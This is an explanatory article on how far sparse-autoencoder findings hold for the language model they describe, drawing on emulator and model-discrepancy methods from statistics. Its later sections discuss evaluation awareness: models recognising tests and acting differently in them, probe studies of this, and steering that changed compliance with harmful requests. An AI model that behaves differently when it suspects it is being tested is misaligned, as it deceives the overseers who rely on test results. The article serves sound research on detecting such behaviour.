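# How far findings from sparse autoencoders hold for the network they describe

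## What a sparse autoencoder keeps of a network and what it leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one. For each word or piece of a word that the larger network processes, the SAE turns a long list of these numbers into a weighted sum of a few components, chosen from many thousands. Many components have recognisable meanings. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as examples from early work on a small language model.

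Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. Researchers hope they will help detect hallucinations, explain unexpected behaviour and prevent deception by AI agents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million components trained on GPT-4. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) describes the release of more than 400 SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models. None of these SAEs reconstructs the network's activations exactly.

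### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for the token, called the activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model with 26 layers, the vector passed from layer to layer has 2,304 numbers.

Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP part (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

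activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is a running total that equals, at any depth, the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Later layers receive information from earlier ones only through this total, which is why Lieberum and colleagues call it a bottleneck. A large error in reconstructing the stream therefore reaches every later layer, while even a large error in reconstructing a single attention or MLP output is a small error in the stream, because each output is typically a small fraction of the total. Researchers train SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but much of the work on larger models has used the residual stream at a single layer.

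### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest way to read an activation is one number at a time, which sometimes works inside an MLP. A nonlinear function there acts on each number (neuron) separately, which is some reason to expect meanings to line up with single neurons. Many neurons are still polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The residual stream has no function that acts on each number separately. An engineer could apply an invertible linear transformation to the whole vector, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a network that computes exactly the same thing from entirely different numbers.

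A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more features than its activation has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) sets out the hypothesis and demonstrates it in small artificial networks. A feature is a variable that the network itself represents, such as whether the text is in French, though the word has no settled definition and Elhage and colleagues discuss three without committing to one. Under the hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

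"Toy Models of Superposition" opens with an example of a small network that has five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour. This overlap is called interference, and it causes little error as long as features are rarely present together.

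Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and that methods such as SAEs can return interpretable components even when there is no superposition. Some known representations also do not fit the idea that each feature is a single direction. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites circular ones in the Mistral and Llama models.

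### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

An SAE takes the superposition picture as given and looks for the directions using nothing but a large sample of activations. Write x for an activation with n numbers. The SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder computes M values from the n numbers, where M is much larger than n, and the function σ sets most of these values to zero. Each value belongs to one latent. Each latent also has a direction, which is its column in the matrix W_dec, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its value, adds up the results and adds a constant vector b_dec to produce the reconstruction, x̂.

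L0 is the number of latents with a value other than zero, usually averaged over many tokens, so a low L0 means a sparse description. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents (32 per dimension) on Gemma 2 2B, at L0s from 80 to 320. The SAEs for Gemma 3 in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) have about 16,000 to one million latents and target L0s from 10 to 150.

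Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, S is a penalty on descriptions that are not sparse, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The main variants differ in how they obtain sparsity:

- L1 SAEs use the sum of the latent values as the penalty, which is easy to train with but also pushes the values of active latents below what they should be.
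- TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k largest values for each token.
- JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, set a value to zero when it falls below a threshold that training fits for each latent, and they penalise L0 directly.

Neither term of the loss compares the latents with the network's own features or accounts for what later layers do with the activation. One partial exception is the work of McDougall and colleagues, who gave a few of their SAEs a short extra round of training that also penalises changes in the network's predictions.

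Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that, for a given training method and dictionary size, it is typically impossible to make the description sparser without making the reconstruction worse. A dictionary that does well on both measures is not necessarily useful. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely large dictionary could have a latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active latent but reveal no structure. In practice, larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, but perhaps not to zero. The curves Gao and colleagues fitted to error against dictionary size matched the data substantially better with a constant term, which represents error that remains however large the dictionary grows.

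### The reconstruction error in a small example

Engels and colleagues define the reconstruction error as the activation minus the reconstruction. It follows that

activation = reconstruction + reconstruction error

An activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term. This holds for every activation and every SAE, good or bad, because the error is defined as the activation minus the reconstruction. The equation is still useful for tracking what the SAE leaves out. A researcher who puts both terms back into the network gets the original computation, but one who puts back only the reconstruction gets a different one.

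Suppose that activations have three numbers and that an SAE has four latents, with the directions d1 = (1, 0, 0), d2 = (0, 1, 0), d3 = (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and d4 = (0, −0.6, −0.8). To keep the arithmetic short, let the encoder take the dot product of the activation with each of these directions, let every threshold be 1, and leave out the constant vectors. For the activation (3, 2, 0.5) the four products are 3, 2, −1.4 and −1.6. Only the first two exceed the threshold, so L0 is 2 and the reconstruction is 3·d1 + 2·d2 = (3, 2, 0). The identity then reads

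(3, 2, 0.5) = (3, 2, 0) + (0, 0, 0.5)

and the squared error is 0.5², or 0.25.

To judge an SAE over many activations, researchers compare its error with that of the crudest possible guess, which is to predict the mean activation every time. The ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation. Explained variance is 1 − FVU. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than the mean. The table applies the same small SAE to four activations, whose mean is (2, 2, 0).

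| Activation | Reconstruction | Reconstruction error | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0.5) | (3, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| (5, 0, −0.5) | (5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −0.5) | 0.25 | 13.25 |
| (0, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 9 |
| (0, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 5 |
| Average | | | 0.625 | 7.125 |

The FVU is 0.625 ÷ 7.125, or about 0.088, so the explained variance is about 0.91. That would be a good score on real activations, where Korznikov and colleagues report an explained variance of about 0.85 for fully trained SAEs. But the reconstruction has lost the third number in every row. A later layer that depends on that number would be missing it, and the FVU would be the same if no later layer used it. Lieberum and colleagues caution that the FVU measures how well the SAE rebuilds activations, not the causal effect of the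 error.

The activation (0, 4, 1) shows how sparsity causes such a loss of information. Its dot product with d3 is 0.8, just under the threshold. Keeping that latent would cut the squared error from 1 to 0.36 but raise L0 from 1 to 2. With an L0 penalty and λ = 1, the training loss is 2 without the latent and 2.36 with it. Training therefore favours leaving the latent out, even though the activation contained the information and the encoder detected it.

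### The network, the reconstruction, the latents and the labels

Statements about SAEs often run together four different objects.

The network is the trained model, with its own weights and activations. Training an SAE on it does not change its outputs, and nobody has a complete list of its features to check the SAE's dictionary against.

The reconstruction is a vector of the same size as the activation and differs from it by the reconstruction error. Since the SAE computes the reconstruction from the activation, the reconstruction cannot contain any information about the token that the activation lacks, and it generally contains less. Peng and colleagues suggest this as a reason classifiers that use SAE latents have failed to beat classifiers that use the original activations.

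The decoder builds the reconstruction from the latents, and different sets of latent values can produce the same reconstruction. In the example above, 0.6·d1 + 0.6·d2 + d3 + d4 equals zero, so the latent values 3.6, 2.6, 1 and 1 give (3, 2, 0), as do the values 3, 2, 0 and 0. The SAE returns the second set because its designers built in a preference for fewer nonzero values. The network itself may or may not use the same parts, and Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE components as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features.

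Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" to distinguish what an SAE has learned from what the network represents. They note that earlier papers normally used "feature" for both, and some recent papers still call the latents features. A sentence such as "the model has a deception feature" can therefore be a statement about the network or only about the SAE's dictionary.

The label is a short description of a latent in ordinary language, such as "Byzantine Empire". There are too many latents for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually show a language model texts on which the latent has high values, next to texts on which it has low values, and ask what the first group has in common. To test the label, they can have a language model mark which texts fit it and compare the marks with the latent's actual values. Labels can pass this test and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe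 a component that was active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an explanation covering every use of "stop" scored well for it.

In a typical finding, a researcher runs a text through the network and the SAE, sees that a latent labeled "deception" is active, and reports that the network was representing deception. This claim about the network is based on a label, a latent and a reconstruction. It can be wrong because the label misdescribes the latent, because the latent corresponds to no feature of the network, or because the reconstruction error contains something that would change the conclusion.

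Barez and colleagues list this among the field's open problems as the "proxy fidelity problem". It also applies to transcoders, a variant that imitates a layer's computation and not just its activations, because two networks can produce the same output through different internal steps. If researchers search a stand-in for a deception mechanism and find none, the network may still have one. Scientists in other fields have a similar difficulty with emulators, which approximate complex models using less computation, and they expect an emulator to come with a statement of its error.

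## Treating the autoencoder as an emulator

Some scientific models are computer programs that take minutes or hours to produce a single answer. O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, calls such a program a simulator. It uses inputs, such as the permeability of a block of rock, to predict something about the physical world, such as how groundwater will flow. Working out how each input affects the prediction can take a million runs, which would require 11.5 days of computing even at one second per run. Statisticians therefore fit an emulator to fewer runs and use it in the simulator's place. Errors can enter both when the emulator approximates the simulator and when the simulator approximates the physical process.

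### Emulators and their error

For each input, an emulator gives a probability distribution for the simulator's output, not just a best guess. O'Hagan sets two requirements. At an input where researchers have already run the simulator, the emulator should return the known output with no uncertainty. At any other input, its mean should be a plausible guess and its spread should realistically reflect the uncertainty about the output. The usual emulator is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. Its uncertainty is zero at each run and grows with distance from the runs. O'Hagan reports that neural networks typically fail the second requirement because they allow too little uncertainty between runs.

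His worked example uses the function x + 3 sin(x/2), which he pretends is slow to compute. He estimates the average output when the input is uncertain and follows a normal distribution with mean 3.5 and standard deviation 1.2. The right answer is 5.966. An emulator built from three runs of the function gives 5.958, with a standard deviation of 0.051, and one built from 13 runs comes within 0.0004 of the right answer. Statisticians call this kind of error code uncertainty, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows.

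Uncertainty about the simulator shrinks only with more runs of the simulator. If a researcher keeps the three-run emulator, treats its mean as the simulator, and takes more and more samples from it, the confidence interval narrows around 5.958. After about 100,000 samples, the interval no longer contains 5.966, because none of the samples added information about the simulator.

### Kennedy and O'Hagan's model

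Even a perfect emulator inherits the faults of its simulator. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, added a term for those faults and illustrated the method with data from a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* gives the model in this form, with slightly different symbols:

observation = simulator at its best parameters + discrepancy + noise

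Y(x) = η(x, θ*) + δ(x) + ε

Here x stands for the conditions of an experiment, η is the simulator, θ is a set of unknown parameters, and θ* is their best values. The discrepancy δ(x) is the systematic difference that remains even at θ*, and ε is random measurement error. The original equation also multiplies the simulator by a scale factor, according to the documentation of mogp-emulator, a software package for emulation.

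The chapter's running example is the time a wiffle ball takes to fall from a given height, measured in 63 drops from 21 heights. The height is x, and the parameters are the acceleration due to gravity and the ball's drag. A simulator that includes both parameters still omits the ball's rotation and disturbances in the air, so the discrepancy accounts for their effects.

More runs of the simulator reduce the emulator error but not the discrepancy, because a simulator that omits rotation omits it on every run. More drops of the ball average out the noise and may help researchers estimate the discrepancy, but only a better simulator reduces it.

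### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, used a small example to show what happens when an analyst leaves the discrepancy out. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives figures for it. A machine turns effort x into work y. The simulator is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, and the true efficiency is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so that

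y = 0.65x ÷ (1 + 0.05x)

The loss is about 5 percent at an effort of 1 and 17 percent at an effort of 4. The loss is almost zero near zero effort, so β is the slope of the real curve at zero.

An analyst who assumes no discrepancy fits a straight line through the origin. The table shows the resulting estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets, for measurements spread evenly over three ranges of effort.

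| Number of measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

For efforts from 2 to 6, the true value lies about 5 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and about 17 with 91, so more data made the analyst more certain of a wrong number. An analyst with data from all three ranges might notice that they give three different efficiencies, but data from one range give little sign of the error because, as O'Hagan points out, it takes a lot of data to see any curvature.

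Predictions outside the range of the data are also wrong. In O'Hagan's other example, an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. Using 91 measurements from early in the warming, the analysis that leaves out model discrepancy predicts a peak temperature of 19.42, with a standard deviation of 1.55, but the real peak is 12.17.

In some applications, the goal is to estimate the parameter itself. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (Spitieris and Steinsland, 2022) fits a simple model of blood flow to a patient's blood pressure. The model's parameters describe the stiffness and resistance of the arteries, which bear on hypertension. A biased estimate would misdescribe the patient's arteries even if the fitted pressure curve looked right.

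Recent work describes the same overconfidence. Andrés Arcones and Unger (2025) write that Bayesian methods paired with inexact models usually give predictions that cannot account for the observed data, and that the resulting uncertainties do not carry over reliably to other quantities. The abstract of a talk, *Misspecification uncertainty in deterministic surrogate models* (2024), describes a similar problem in surrogates, which are fast approximations of slow calculations. Researchers usually fit a surrogate by minimising a loss that leaves out its inability to match the calculation exactly. As a result, they severely underestimate the uncertainty in its parameters, and the estimated uncertainty vanishes as the data grow. An SAE is similar because it also uses a restricted form to approximate an exact calculation.

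Even without a surrogate, intervals can contain the true value less often than they should. In *Uncertainty-aware damage identification in short-span bridges via physics-informed variational autoencoder*, Fernandez-Navamuel, Omella and colleagues (2026) estimate damage to a bridge from its vibrations, using an exact solver instead of the usual surrogate. In tests on simulated bridges, their 95 percent intervals contained the true stiffness 90 percent of the time. This fell to 88.5 percent when damage was concentrated in smaller stretches than in the training data. They attribute the shortfall to variational inference, which replaces the exact probability distribution with a simpler one. They could detect it because they had simulated the bridges and knew the true damage.

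### Why data cannot separate a parameter from the discrepancy

Adding a discrepancy term to the simple machine does not by itself recover the right efficiency. For any value of θ, some discrepancy function makes the sum match reality r(x) exactly:

δ(x) = r(x) − η(x, θ)

At an effort of 4, the real machine does 2.17 units of work. If β is 0.65, the simulator gives 2.60 and the discrepancy is −0.43. If β is 0.50, the simulator gives 2.00 and the discrepancy is +0.17. At every other effort, too, some discrepancy makes up the difference for any β, so even unlimited, noiseless data would be consistent with any β. Statisticians say that the parameter and the discrepancy are not identifiable.

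Kennedy and O'Hagan's method chooses among these combinations using a prior, a probability distribution representing the analyst's beliefs before seeing the data. Their prior for the discrepancy is a Gaussian process, which has a mean of zero in the simple-machine study. The estimate of β then has a much wider margin, which no longer tightens around a wrong value as data accumulate, but the estimate still misses 0.65. The prior treats positive and negative discrepancies as equally likely, whereas friction only reduces the work.

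Better estimates of the parameter need knowledge from outside the data. In a further analysis, O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero and flat at zero effort, and falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, as anyone who knew about friction would expect. He concludes that better prior knowledge of the discrepancy gives a better chance of getting the parameter right. *Bayesian calibration of a numerical code for prediction* (Carmassi, Barbillon and colleagues, 2019) notes that identifiability came up in the published discussion of the 2001 paper. It also cites later work by Tuo and Wu in which the estimate depends on the prior chosen for the discrepancy.

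Prediction is much less sensitive to this problem. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, studied a predictor that runs the simulator with a given θ at the conditions where observations exist and subtracts the results from the observations. It then interpolates these differences to a new condition and adds them to the simulator's output there. A wrong θ changes both the simulator's output and the differences, and these changes largely cancel where observations are dense. Tuo and Wu proved, under smoothness assumptions, that the predictions converge on the true process as the observations fill the region, even though the method can give unreasonable parameter estimates.

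The result holds only inside the region the observations cover. For the simple machine, more data from efforts of 0 to 4 improve predictions at an effort of 1.5 but not at 6, because the data contain no information about the discrepancy at 6.

### History matching

When there is no single true parameter value to estimate, history matching can identify which values the observations rule out. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) describes it as a search for every input that reproduces the observations acceptably well, given all the relevant uncertainties. The method needs only means and variances, not full probability distributions.

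The usual measure is implausibility. For an observation z and a parameter value θ it is

I(θ) = |z − E[η(θ)]| ÷ √(V_emulator + V_discrepancy + V_noise)

where E[η(θ)] is the emulator's mean for the simulator's output and each V is a variance. Researchers commonly discard a value if its implausibility exceeds 3.

Suppose an analyst measures 2.17 units of work from the simple machine at an effort of 4, and the standard deviations are 0.05 for the emulator, 0.2 for the discrepancy and 0.05 for the noise. The variances add up to 0.0025 + 0.04 + 0.0025 = 0.045, so the combined standard deviation is 0.212. If the analyst leaves out the discrepancy, the variances add up to 0.005 and the combined standard deviation is 0.071.

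| β | Predicted work | Difference from 2.17 | Implausibility | Implausibility without discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 2.16 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.65 (true) | 2.60 | 0.43 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 0.75 | 3.00 | 0.83 | 3.9 | 11.7 |

The analyst discards 0.75 and keeps the other two values when the discrepancy is included, but discards the true efficiency when it is left out. A low implausibility does not show that a value is right. In this example, 0.54 has a lower implausibility than the true efficiency.

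The discrepancy variance in this calculation is an assumption, but Goldstein and colleagues describe how to measure part of it. They run variants of the simulator, for instance with a finer grid, with random noise at each step, or with different values for numbers that are normally fixed. The average difference between the original and the variants estimates a bias, and the spread of the variants estimates a variance. Internal discrepancy is their term for the part that such experiments can measure. External discrepancy is everything else, including the effects of processes nobody thought to include and anything researchers could have measured but lacked the time or resources to.

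### Checking an emulator on new runs

Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, test emulators against runs of the simulator that played no part in building them. For each new run they compute

standardised error = (simulator output − emulator mean) ÷ emulator standard deviation

If the emulator represents the simulator properly, these errors behave roughly like draws from a standard normal distribution, and only about one in 20 has an absolute value above 2. Many large errors indicate a systematic problem, but a single one may be due to chance or a local fault, and a few more runs nearby can help show which.

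The pattern of large errors helps to locate the fault in an emulator. Large errors of the same sign in one region suggest that the emulator's mean has the wrong shape there. If large errors cluster close to the original runs, the emulator probably relies too much on nearby runs. Large errors with no pattern may mean that the overall variance is wrong. Unexpectedly small errors are also a problem, because they suggest that the emulator overstates its uncertainty. The new runs have to cover the whole region where researchers intend to use the emulator, because it can pass every test and still fail in any part they leave out.

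### The same terms for a sparse autoencoder

A language model is a computer program, so in this vocabulary the network is the simulator and the SAE is an emulator. The network doesn't have to simulate a physical process for the comparison to hold, because the claims are about the network itself.

An SAE is less flexible than a Gaussian process, which can come as close as one likes to any smooth function, given enough runs. For each activation, an SAE can only add up a few directions from a fixed dictionary. If the network's activations do not have this sparse linear form, the SAE will have a discrepancy, meaning error that remains however much text it trains on, just as a straight line never fits a machine with friction. A larger dictionary relaxes the form, but the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted still had a constant term.

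| Computer experiments | Simple machine | Sparse autoencoder | Literal or analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the conclusion | The real machine | The network | Literal |
| Observations | Measured work | Recorded activations | Literal, but with no measurement noise |
| Assumed form | Work is proportional to effort | Sparse linear form | Literal |
| Fitted parameters | β | The dictionary | Literal for the fitted numbers, analogy if they are supposed to have true values |
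| Meaning given to a parameter | "Efficiency" | A latent's label | Analogy |
| Discrepancy | Loss to friction | Error left by the best dictionary of a given size and sparsity | Literal for activations, analogy for features |
| Error that shrinks with more data | Standard deviation of the estimate | Error from too little training | Analogy |

As the row on meaning shows, the analyst of the simple machine is wrong to read 0.528 as the machine's efficiency. The number correctly describes the straight line that fits best between efforts of 2 and 6. Similarly, a latent can be useful for rebuilding activations even if the label "deception" misdescribes what the network represents.

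Goldstein and colleagues provide a published basis for part of this mapping, because internal discrepancy is a gap that researchers can measure by running a program. But they developed the idea for simulators of real-world systems, and applying it to SAEs is an analogy. Barez and colleagues describe a similar concern about SAEs in interpretability terms, as the "proxy fidelity problem".

### Where the comparison fails

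O'Hagan's definition of an emulator requires a probability distribution, but a standard SAE returns a single reconstruction with no margin of error. The FVU is an average over many activations, so it does not give the likely error for a particular activation or conclusion. Researchers who want to use an SAE as an emulator have to estimate the margin of error separately.

SAE researchers are in a better position than most scientists to account for discrepancy, because they can measure much of what a climate scientist, for example, has to assume. mogp-emulator's documentation describes the discrepancy of a physical model as a modelling tool that has no true value of its own and stands in for an extremely complex difference. The reconstruction error of an SAE, by contrast, is an exact vector that anyone with access to the network can compute for any activation. Researchers can also run the network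 on any text, replace an activation with its reconstruction, and see what changes.

Anything nobody has measured still counts as external discrepancy. If a network behaves deceptively only in rare situations, tests on ordinary text may reveal as little about those situations as efforts of 0 to 4 reveal about an effort of 6. Running more ordinary text through the SAE alone would not help, for the same reason that drawing 100,000 samples from O'Hagan's three-run emulator did not help.

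Exact measurement of the error also leaves open which dictionary is right. Take the activation (3, 2, 0.5) from the earlier example, which the SAE rebuilt from two latents as (3, 2, 0). A different SAE might have a latent with the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). Its value for this activation would be 3.6, and then

(3, 2, 0.5) = (2.88, 2.16, 0) + (0.12, −0.16, 0.5)

The second SAE has a squared error of 0.29, compared with 0.25 for the first, but it uses one latent where the first uses two. With an L0 penalty and λ = 1, the training loss is 2.25 for the first and 1.29 for the second, so training would favour the second on this activation. The preference for sparsity acts as a prior. If it is a poor guide to how the network represents things, more training data will not correct the resulting error.

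This matters because people use SAEs to explain networks, not just to predict their activations. Tuo and Wu's result is a reason not to treat accurate prediction as evidence for an explanation. Even if one dictionary's reconstructions preserve the network's behaviour, those of other dictionaries may do so too.

The simple machine's efficiency is defined independently of the simulator, as the slope of the real curve at zero effort. An SAE's latents have no agreed definition of this kind, which makes them closer to O'Hagan's heated object. The simulator for that object assumes exponential cooling, but the real object does not cool exponentially, so the cooling parameter has no obvious true value. O'Hagan had to choose a definition, which gave 0.413, before he could call any estimate wrong.

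For an SAE, it is often easier to choose a quantity that can be measured in the network itself, such as how far an output falls when a researcher removes a certain direction from an activation. Suppose someone uses an SAE to predict a fall of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the output falls by 0.25. The standardised error is (0.25 − 0.40) ÷ 0.05 = −3, which is large enough to count against the prediction whether or not the latent corresponds to a feature.

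## Stating the claim and the quantity it depends on

An SAE can be accurate enough for one claim about a network but not for another, so a researcher has to decide which quantity in the network the claim is about before asking how large the SAE's error is. Statisticians call this target quantity an estimand. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should specify it explicitly.

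The main example is refusal. If the activations at a layer predict whether a network will refuse a request, a classifier can decode refusal from that layer, but the layer may not compute refusal. If changing those activations changes how often the network refuses, then intervening there works under the conditions of the test. The network may still have other refusal mechanisms, and the intervention may not work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

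### Why one error figure is not enough

The small SAE in the earlier example loses only the third number of each activation. Its overall FVU is 0.088, but the FVU calculated separately for each number is 0 for the first two and 1 for the third. The reconstruction error therefore doesn't affect a claim about the first number, but it makes the SAE useless for a claim about the third.

Some claims can be wrong even when there is no reconstruction error. For example, changing a latent's label from "deception" to "fiction" doesn't change the FVU, although one label must be worse than the other.

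### Six claims about one latent

Developers test a network before release and assume that it will behave the same way afterwards. This assumption fails if the network can recognise a test and behaves differently in one, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose that an SAE has a latent labelled "the model suspects it is being tested". An auditor might make six different claims about it:

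- Readable: the activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, so a monitor could flag the tests that the network has recognised.
- Label: the latent responds to testing itself, not to something that usually accompanies it, so a high value is a reason to distrust a test result.
- One unit: the network represents "being tested" as a single variable, so it is enough to watch this latent.
- Cause: a higher value makes the network refuse more harmful requests, so it looks safer in tests than it is.
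- Circuit: the network recognises a multiple-choice format, infers that it is in a test, and refuses for that reason.
- Absence: the latent stayed at zero throughout a safety test, so the network did not suspect anything and developers can take the result at face value.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale with six levels, from "some decoder can extract information about the feature" to "the explanation predicts behaviour it was not fitted to". Shi, Li and colleagues stress that evidence for one level does not automatically support another. All six levels are positive claims, so claims that a feature is absent need separate treatment.

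| Claim | Target quantity | Error that threatens the claim | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | How well a classifier separates tests from ordinary use, given the original activations | The SAE loses the information, or the classifier relies on a correlated cue | Train on the original activations and test on new kinds of prompt |
| Label | Difference in the latent's value between tests and ordinary prompts that are otherwise alike | The label names the wrong one of several things that occur together | Vary those things separately |
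| One unit | Share of the network's information about testing that lies along the latent's direction | The concept is spread over several latents, or the direction depends on the prompts or the dictionary | Compare directions from other prompts and other dictionaries |
| Cause | Change in an output when a researcher edits the latent's contribution to the activation | The edit also removes the reconstruction error, or the researcher mistakes a correlation for an effect | Edit the original activation, keep the error, and compare with random edits of the same size |
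| Circuit | Effect that passes through each proposed step | The stand-in reaches the same output by different steps | Intervene on the same steps in the original network |
| Absence | Strongest signal about testing anywhere in the activation | The signal is in the reconstruction error or in latents with other labels | Search the error and the original activations with a method that finds known cases |

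### What studies of evaluation awareness have found

Most of the evidence on evaluation awareness comes from probes, which are simple classifiers applied to activations. Like a latent, a probe is usually a direction with a label, so many of the same mistakes are possible.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt as a direction. At the best layer of each of six open networks, this direction separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen benchmark prompt scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is chance. This result supports the claim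 that the activations distinguish benchmark prompts from real conversations. SAE error does not affect it, because the probes used the original activations.

A probe's accuracy does not show what it detects. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the standard way, with benchmark questions as tests and chat messages as ordinary use. The probe classified 98.8 percent of the benchmark questions as tests, but it also classified 94.5 percent of ordinary user requests as tests once they had the format of a benchmark question, and it missed every conversational test prompt. It had mostly learned the format. When Devbunova trained a new probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, false alarms fell to 7.2 percent and the probe recognised all the conversational test prompts. But those prompts all came from a single dataset,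 so the new probe may have partly learned to recognise the dataset.

There may also be no single direction to label. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) framed the same task texts with 36 combinations of wording, pairing each of six wordings that announced a test with each of six that suggested ordinary use. Two directions built from the same wording but different texts were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Directions built from different wordings had an average similarity of only 0.37. About 27 percent of the variation in direction was common to all the wordings, but most of the variation depended on the experimenter's choice of words.

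*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe direction with the latents of an SAE in a small pilot on Gemma 3 1B. No latent had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe direction, and most of the latents whose activations differed strongly between tests and ordinary use responded to formatting. One possible explanation, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) develops for SAEs in general, is that a concept can occupy a curved surface in activation space, with each latent covering only a patch of it. Someone who interprets one latent alone may then find no meaning in it, or the wrong one.

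Causal claims need an intervention. Heidari and colleagues had a language model score each network's output from 0 to 3 for awareness of being tested. Across individual prompts, the correlation between this score and the probe's score was below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer. Yet when they added the probe direction to the activations of Qwen and Olmo networks, the average score from the language model rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points. A direction can therefore affect an output that it barely predicts, and the reverse also happens. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that correlations do not in general determine the effect of an intervention.

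The auditor's causal claim, that suspicion makes the network refuse more, would have been wrong for Llama 3.1 8B and the direction that Nayan and colleagues tested. When they pushed the network towards "evaluation" at three layers at once, it complied with more harmful requests, and pushing it towards "deployment" made it comply with fewer. The changes were about 7.5 percentage points, and pushing it along random directions did not reproduce them.

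### Keeping the error in place

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe a way to edit a latent without also removing the reconstruction error:

edited activation = original activation + (new value − old value) × latent's direction

In the small example, changing the first latent from 3 to 0 turns the activation (3, 2, 0.5) into (0, 2, 0.5). If a researcher instead put the edited reconstruction into the network, the activation would become (0, 2, 0). The third number would change too, and any effect of that change would look like an effect of the latent.

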